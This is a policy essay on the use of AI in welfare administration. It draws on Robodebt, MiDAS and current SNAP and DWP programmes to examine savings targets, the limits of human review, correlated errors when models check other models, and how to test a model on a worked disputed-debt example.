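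Michigan, which ran MiDAS, now uses an AI tool to review applications for food assistance. The tool runs on Google's Vertex AI platform and flags discrepancies for staff, who remain responsible for every decision, according to Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reported that the tool carried out 17,500 reviews in three months and identified US$150,000 in potential payment errors. That is about US$8.60 per review. The state has not disclosed how often the tool flags correct cases.

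Nevada has spent about US$1 million on a similar system from SAS, the software company that claimants sued over MiDAS. West Virginia has bought the same product, and Florida's legislature has approved US$4 million for machine learning. Agencies also have a defensive reason to adopt AI. Chad Bungard, of the US Social Security Administration's inspector general's office, said criminals are turning to AI to commit fraud (Graham, 2026, *AI ‘is changing the game’ in fraud threats and prevention efforts*).

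### Institution or technology

One way to test whether a finding applies to more capable AI is to ask whether the same agency would probably have failed in the same way with much better software. If so, the cause lay in the institution, and buying a better system will not remove it.

It is often uncertain which findings apply to more capable AI. Carney reports that researchers largely agree on Robodebt's harms but disagree about how much the law, the bureaucracy and the technology each contributed. In most cases, the causes worked together. Income averaging was a bad method, but it did so much damage because managers wanted to raise debts and lawyers kept quiet.

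| Finding | Where the cause lay | Does it apply to more capable AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings became the objective | Institution | Yes | Ministers set the target, whatever the software |
| Nobody properly tested legality | Institution | Yes | Officials had the legal advice and avoided it |
| Managers blocked warnings | Institution | Yes, perhaps more | Fewer staff may see individual cases |
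| Recipients had to disprove debts | Institution | Yes | An agency can still treat silence as proof |
| Records were incomplete | Both | Partly | A model can search the whole file but cannot supply a missing payslip |
| Risk scores burdened some groups more | Both | Yes | New models may learn from the same old investigations |
| Human review missed errors | Both | Yes, in a changed form | Reasons will be more persuasive, and reviewers may be less accurate than the system |
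| Errors went uncorrected | Both | Yes, and they get harder to find | Wrong decisions may have no formula in common |
| Decisions were rigid | Both | Perhaps not | A model can consider unusual facts if the law allows it |

None of these inquiries dealt with a system that might act against its instructions or behave differently when tested, so their findings provide no direct evidence about those risks.

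### Targets, legality and warnings

Michigan's food assistance programme already has a financial target that could distort its use of AI. Under a 2025 federal law, states whose payment error rate is 6 per cent or more will have to pay up to 15 per cent of the cost of benefits. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reported that the state's rate was nearly 10 per cent. The department has said that its AI tool is partly meant to prepare for this law.

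The main error rate counts overpayments and underpayments, but it leaves out eligible people who were wrongly refused. Suppose a state pays out US$100 million, US$9 million of it in error, and staff start refusing every doubtful application. They avoid US$5 million in wrong payments, but also turn away eligible families who should have received another US$5 million. The error rate falls from 9 per cent to 4.4 per cent:

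(9 − 5) / (100 − 10) ≈ 0.044

The state now avoids the federal charge, although it treats eligible families worse than before. A more accurate tool would let the state lower its error rate honestly, but the state would still be rewarded for lowering it by treating eligible families worse. The ACLU of Michigan (2026), a civil liberties group, cited both MiDAS and the federal charge when it asked the state for records about the tool.

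David Knezek, the department's chief operating officer, told state senators that the tool would target cases likely to contain a payment error, then described these as the cases "most likely for fraud". The federal error rate does not measure fraud, and most errors are unintentional. Knezek may have misspoken, but the same confusion of error with fraud led to tens of thousands of accusations under MiDAS.

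DWP has committed to gross savings of £14.6 billion from fraud, error and debt work by the end of 2030–31. This commitment gives managers a reason to prefer models that produce more recoveries, although it does not mean that the models will make false accusations. Someone outside the savings programme should therefore measure how many of those recoveries are correct.

Rebecca Fawcett, who leads Australia's main public service union, told a federal inquiry that governments may mistake the extra capacity AI gives staff for budget savings, according to The Queenslander's *Burnout warning as AI rolled out for public servants* (2026). Her union has an interest in protecting jobs, but Robodebt supports her concern, because its ministers committed to savings before anyone knew whether the method worked.

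Capable AI could make careful review much cheaper without easing this pressure. At the earlier estimate of A$160 for a two-hour review, the 681,292 reviews in one Robodebt programme would have cost about A$109 million. If a language model could do the reading for A$5 a case, they would cost about A$3.4 million. But careful reviews would also have found that many of the debts did not exist, so the department would have missed its savings target even if the reviews had been free.

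Better software would not have fixed the legal problem either. A language model given the Social Security Act and a description of averaging could probably have spotted the conflict, but government lawyers spotted it in 2014 and no official wanted to act on what they found. An official who dislikes a model's legal analysis can also rephrase the question until the model gives a preferred answer, which is easier than getting a second opinion from a colleague.

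*Use of Automated Decision-Making by Government* (Sacher and Santow, 2025) argues for a more demanding rule, that agencies should not use AI in administrative decisions unless they can show, both before deployment and over time, that it fits the legislation. The requirement to keep showing this over time would have covered the job-seeker penalties, where the software stayed the same after the law changed.

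Warnings from staff may become rarer as AI takes over casework. Colleen Taylor recognised Robodebt's errors because she was handling files herself. An officer who reads only a model's summary may never see the payslip that would have raised a doubt. Ikini Frape, a union delegate, asked the federal inquiry what staff could do to speak up when a system is wrong, "as they tried to do during robodebt". An agency could program a second system to report unusual patterns, but the report would still go to a manager, who might file it without acting on it.

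### Reviewing a system that is usually right

Robodebt and MiDAS were wrong so often that almost any competent review would have improved their decisions. With an accurate system this is no longer certain. Let *e* be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong decisions that reviewers correct, and *g* the share of right decisions that they reverse by mistake. The share of decisions still wrong after review is

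*e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*g*

Suppose reviewers correct 60 per cent of the wrong decisions and mistakenly reverse 5 per cent of the right ones.

| Wrong before review | Wrong after review |
|---|---|
| 40% | 19% |
| 10% | 8.5% |
| 5% | 6.8% |
| 1% | 5.4% |

In this example, the same reviewers halve the errors of a bad system but increase those of a good one. Their review reduces errors only when the system's error rate is above about 7.7 per cent. An agency therefore has to know the error rates of both its system and its reviewers to tell whether review is helping.

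The calculation counts every error equally, which is misleading in welfare enforcement. Confirming a false debt may force a person on a low income to borrow to pay it, whereas cancelling a genuine one loses the government some money. An agency could let reviewers cancel debts but not add to them, and accept a few more errors overall so that fewer people are charged for debts they don't owe.

Reviewers will also have to judge explanations that look complete but may be wrong. Robodebt's letters did not explain how the department had calculated the debt, and a curious officer could at least notice that the explanation was missing. A language model can write clear reasons, with references to the file, as fluently for a wrong result as for a right one, and those reasons may not describe how it reached the result. It took an outside academic to notice the invented citations in Deloitte's AI-assisted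 review.

A useful check is therefore to have reviewers decide a sample of cases before they see the model's answers. When the two answers to a case differ, a third person can check the case documents. This takes longer than approving a well-written answer from the model, but it lets the agency estimate *h* and *g*.

### Ben Green and the defenders of human oversight

Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms at the University of Michigan, argues that policies requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared what 41 such policies require people to do with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight expected of them, so the policies make flawed systems look acceptable and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the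 results.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the system only with democratic approval.

The welfare cases strongly support Green's second criticism. In the Netherlands, parents lost a legal protection because caseworkers were involved, and HMRC defended its child benefit checks by pointing out that staff had made each decision. Services Australia and DWP now offer the same reassurance about their AI, but neither statement includes evidence of how often staff catch mistakes.

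Defenders of oversight rules can reply that weak review should be improved. Sacher and Santow want "genuine human oversight" of decisions that affect people's legal rights, and systems that staff can easily override. They would let a person substitute a new decision only if it would be at least as accurate, which concedes some of Green's point. Michele Gilman, a law professor who represents benefit recipients, told Michigan Advance, in the article that Route Fifty republished, that Americans have a constitutional right to human review at some point. She added that reviewers need to understand the system's limits, and that nobody could explain MiDAS's findings well enough for review to be meaningful.

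*Humans in the Loop* (2023), by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, argues that a person in the process can serve purposes other than correcting errors, such as treating the claimant with dignity, slowing a decision down or taking responsibility for it, and that lawmakers should specify which of these they intend. On this view, a reviewer who is less accurate than the model may still be worth having, for example to hear a claimant out, but an agency should not present that reviewer as a protection against error.

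Green's proposal depends on agencies giving honest evidence to the people who approve their systems, but in 2015 officials gave cabinet a misleading proposal for Robodebt. His first stage would help most if an outside body collected the evidence. Democratic approval does not guarantee fairness either, since the Dutch parliament itself passed the rigid benefits law. The defenders are right that removing people altogether is risky, but merely requiring a human somewhere in the process would have changed little in most of these schemes.

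### AI that checks AI

If people are too slow or too trusting to check a model, an agency might use another model to do it. Some of the evidence for this is encouraging. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to criticise computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported some that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

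Code is a favourable test because people can usually check whether it works by running it, which they cannot do with a decision about whether a benefit claimant worked in March.

The bigger problem is that models tend to make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

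Suppose a model decides 20,000 cases a week and gets 5 per cent, or 1,000, wrong. If a second model checks its decisions and misses 10 per cent of those errors, 100 remain. If the second model shares many of the first's blind spots and misses half, 500 remain. The agency will see the two models agree in nearly every case and may take this as proof of accuracy.

A second check is more useful when it uses different evidence from the first. Michigan's investigators relied on the same averaged wages as its software, so they could repeat its errors. An agency could have one model assess the file and another look only at employers' payroll reports, or instruct the second to find the best case for the claimant. It should still have people examine a random sample of cases, including some where the models agreed.

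### Finding errors that share no formula

Averaging had one practical advantage for the victims. Once the government conceded that averages alone could not prove a debt, it could search for every debt that relied on an average. It cancelled these debts as a group, including those of people who had never complained.

A language model may misread a handwritten payslip in one case and overlook a telephone note in another. These errors don't come from a shared formula, so one claimant's successful appeal may not help anyone else. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) points out that algorithms that learn from data tend to be much less predictable than those that people program. Jie Lu, a professor of AI, told an Australian Senate inquiry that generative AI can also give different answers to the same input, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*.

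Random samples remain the best way to measure the overall error rate, but they can miss rare problems. Suppose a model misreads the payslips of one group of employers, which affects one case in 500. The chance that a random sample of 400 contains none of these cases is

(1 − 1/500)^400 ≈ 0.45

The agency will therefore miss the problem completely almost half the time. At 20,000 cases a week, it would wrong about 40 people a week, or about 2,000 a year.

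Updates make this harder because they can change which cases a model gets wrong without changing its accuracy. Suppose an agency tests two versions of a model on the same 1,000 old cases, and each gets 50 wrong. If only 20 of the errors overlap, the new version is wrong about 30 people whom the old version treated correctly. An agency that compares only the totals will not notice. To catch these changes, it needs to keep a fixed set of cases, run each new version on them, and have someone look at every result that changes. It also needs to record which version handled each claim. Sacher and Santow would require agencies to show that a system's results for common inputs do not get worse over time.

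Models are arguably easier to examine than people. An agency can give a model 1,000 files, change only the claimant's nationality, and compare the results, which it could never do with the same caseworker on the same day. Anton van den Hengel, another professor who gave evidence to the Senate inquiry, said one can ask a machine how biased it is and get "the true answer", which is too optimistic if it means asking a language model about itself. The ARC Centre, an Australian research body on automated decisions, replied that finding bias does not fix it, and that attempts to control bias in a model's output have not yet proved effective. Amsterdam's experience with Smart Check supports both arguments.

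A capable model could also help an agency correct its mistakes. After discovering one misread payslip, the agency could have the model search millions of old files for similar documents. Robodebt's victims did not need such a search because the errors were more uniform, but people wronged by more varied errors probably would.

### Whether reading the whole file is discretion

Older software could be rigid because it used only the facts its designers had chosen. A language model can read an explanation nobody expected, such as that a claimant missed a morning appointment because their child was sick. It could also detect that a Dutch parent was only €115.44 short on a bill of nearly €12,000. Detecting this would not have helped the parent, though, because officials then interpreted the law as requiring them to reclaim everything.

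Where the law does allow discretion, it is less clear whether a model can lawfully exercise it. A decision-maker generally has to consider relevant circumstances, ignore irrelevant ones, and be willing to depart from a policy when a case calls for it. A model might do this as well as an overworked official. It would also be more consistent, and claimants who write badly or lack a lawyer might benefit from having their claims read carefully.

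But discretion is also a power that parliament gives to someone who can answer for its use. Australian courts have not settled whether that must always be a person. Sacher and Santow would prohibit automating any discretionary part of a decision except in exceptional circumstances. They would apply the same rule to any system likely to narrow an official's discretion, so an AI recommendation that officials nearly always follow could break that rule.

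Consistency can also hide a fixed rule. If a model rejects almost every excuse that involves missed public transport, it is applying a policy that nobody wrote down or approved. Officials would probably disagree about some of these cases, which would give claimants a chance on review, but if every office used the same model, they would all apply the same view.

It therefore makes sense to let a model collect the facts relevant to a discretionary decision and leave the judgment to an official, who should see the arguments for and against leniency. Parliament could go further and let software waive penalties but never impose them. That would probably reduce legal challenges, since few people appeal against a decision in their favour, but the software would still need testing for unequal treatment.

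### The commission's warning and its optimism

In a brief discussion of future automation, the Robodebt commission warned that programmes using "more sophisticated AI and automation" could have "even more disastrous effects", partly because it would be harder to understand how and why they went wrong, according to Information Age. It also concluded that removing human intervention had been a key factor in the harm. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reported that the commission wanted organisations and individuals who develop or operate AI systems to be accountable for how those systems work.

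It accepted the potential benefits of automation and AI "when done well", Public Spectrum reports, but thought that systems that put efficiency above people would probably keep doing harm even after the legal problems were solved.

The warning about complexity is only partly convincing. Averaging can be explained with one division, and many people inside the government understood the problem well before the scheme ended, yet it ran for more than four years. A simple, transparent method therefore protects people only if someone who understands the problem has the power to stop the scheme.

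Complexity matters more after a scheme has failed, when investigators have to work out what happened. Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* points out that it took Senate hearings, court cases and a royal commission to establish the details even of Robodebt, and that people may never learn the precise reasoning behind an AI decision. An inquiry into a language model would need the model's instructions, earlier versions and records of individual cases, so the agency would have to keep these while the model was in use.

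Some witnesses to the Senate inquiry drew a stricter conclusion. Castlepoint Systems, a software company, argued that agencies should not use language models where a wrong decision could harm someone, because people cannot easily contest a decision if nobody can trace how it was made. The company's products use explainable AI, so it has a commercial interest in this view. A ban would also rule out uses that help claimants, such as searching a file for evidence that they owe nothing. The commission more sensibly judges a system by its design and controls. However, "when done well" needs a test, and the commission's recommendations do not set an error rate above which an agency must stop using a system.

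### A language model and a disputed debt

Suppose a casual worker received benefits for five fortnights and then moved to full-time work. An employer's report shows A$3,600 in pay over six fortnights, including the first one in the new job. The agency suspects an overpayment, which the worker denies. As in the earlier example, the full benefit is A$600 and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100.

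| Fortnight | Income reported | Payslip on file | Benefit paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A$200 | A$200 | A$550 |
| 2 | A$200 | A$200 | A$550 |
| 3 | A$300 | A$300 | A$500 |
| 4 | A$300 | A$300 | A$500 |
| 5 | A$300 | Missing | A$500 |
| 6 | Off benefit | Missing | Nil |

Robodebt's method would divide A$3,600 by six and assume the worker earned A$600 each fortnight. On that assumption, the worker would have been entitled to A$350 a fortnight, or A$1,750 in total. The agency paid A$2,600, so the alleged debt would be A$850.

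A language model could do much better by reading the file. The payslips confirm the first four fortnights, so any debt must come from the fifth. The employer paid A$2,600 across the fifth and sixth fortnights. On this evidence, the debt could be anything from nothing, if the worker earned A$300 of that in the fifth, to the whole A$500 payment, if the worker earned A$1,300 or more in the fifth.

Suppose the file also contains a note of a phone call in which the worker said full-time hours would begin in fortnight 6. This makes the lower figure more likely but doesn't prove it. A good system would draft a question to the employer about the pay for fortnight 5 and recommend against raising a debt until the employer replies.

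The same model could easily produce a worse result. If instructed to give a best estimate of the debt, it may divide the remaining A$2,600 equally between the last two fortnights, which is income averaging again, over two fortnights instead of six. The result would be a well-written finding, with accurate references to four payslips, that the worker earned about A$1,300 in fortnight 5 and owes A$500. A reviewer with ten minutes would find that the payslips match and the arithmetic is right, and might miss the averaging.

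The agency could test for this without accusing anyone, before it uses the system. It could take old cases with complete payslips, remove a payslip from each, and run the model again. Losing a document may make the model's estimate less certain, but it should never create a debt. If it does, the model is treating missing evidence as proof that someone owes money.

An official would still have to decide what to do if the employer never replied. The law may allow a debt if other evidence is strong enough, but here the agency has only the employer's total for six fortnights, payslips for the first four and a telephone note, and the worker denies owing anything. The official should drop the A$500, even though an agency that counts only recoveries would record that as a loss.
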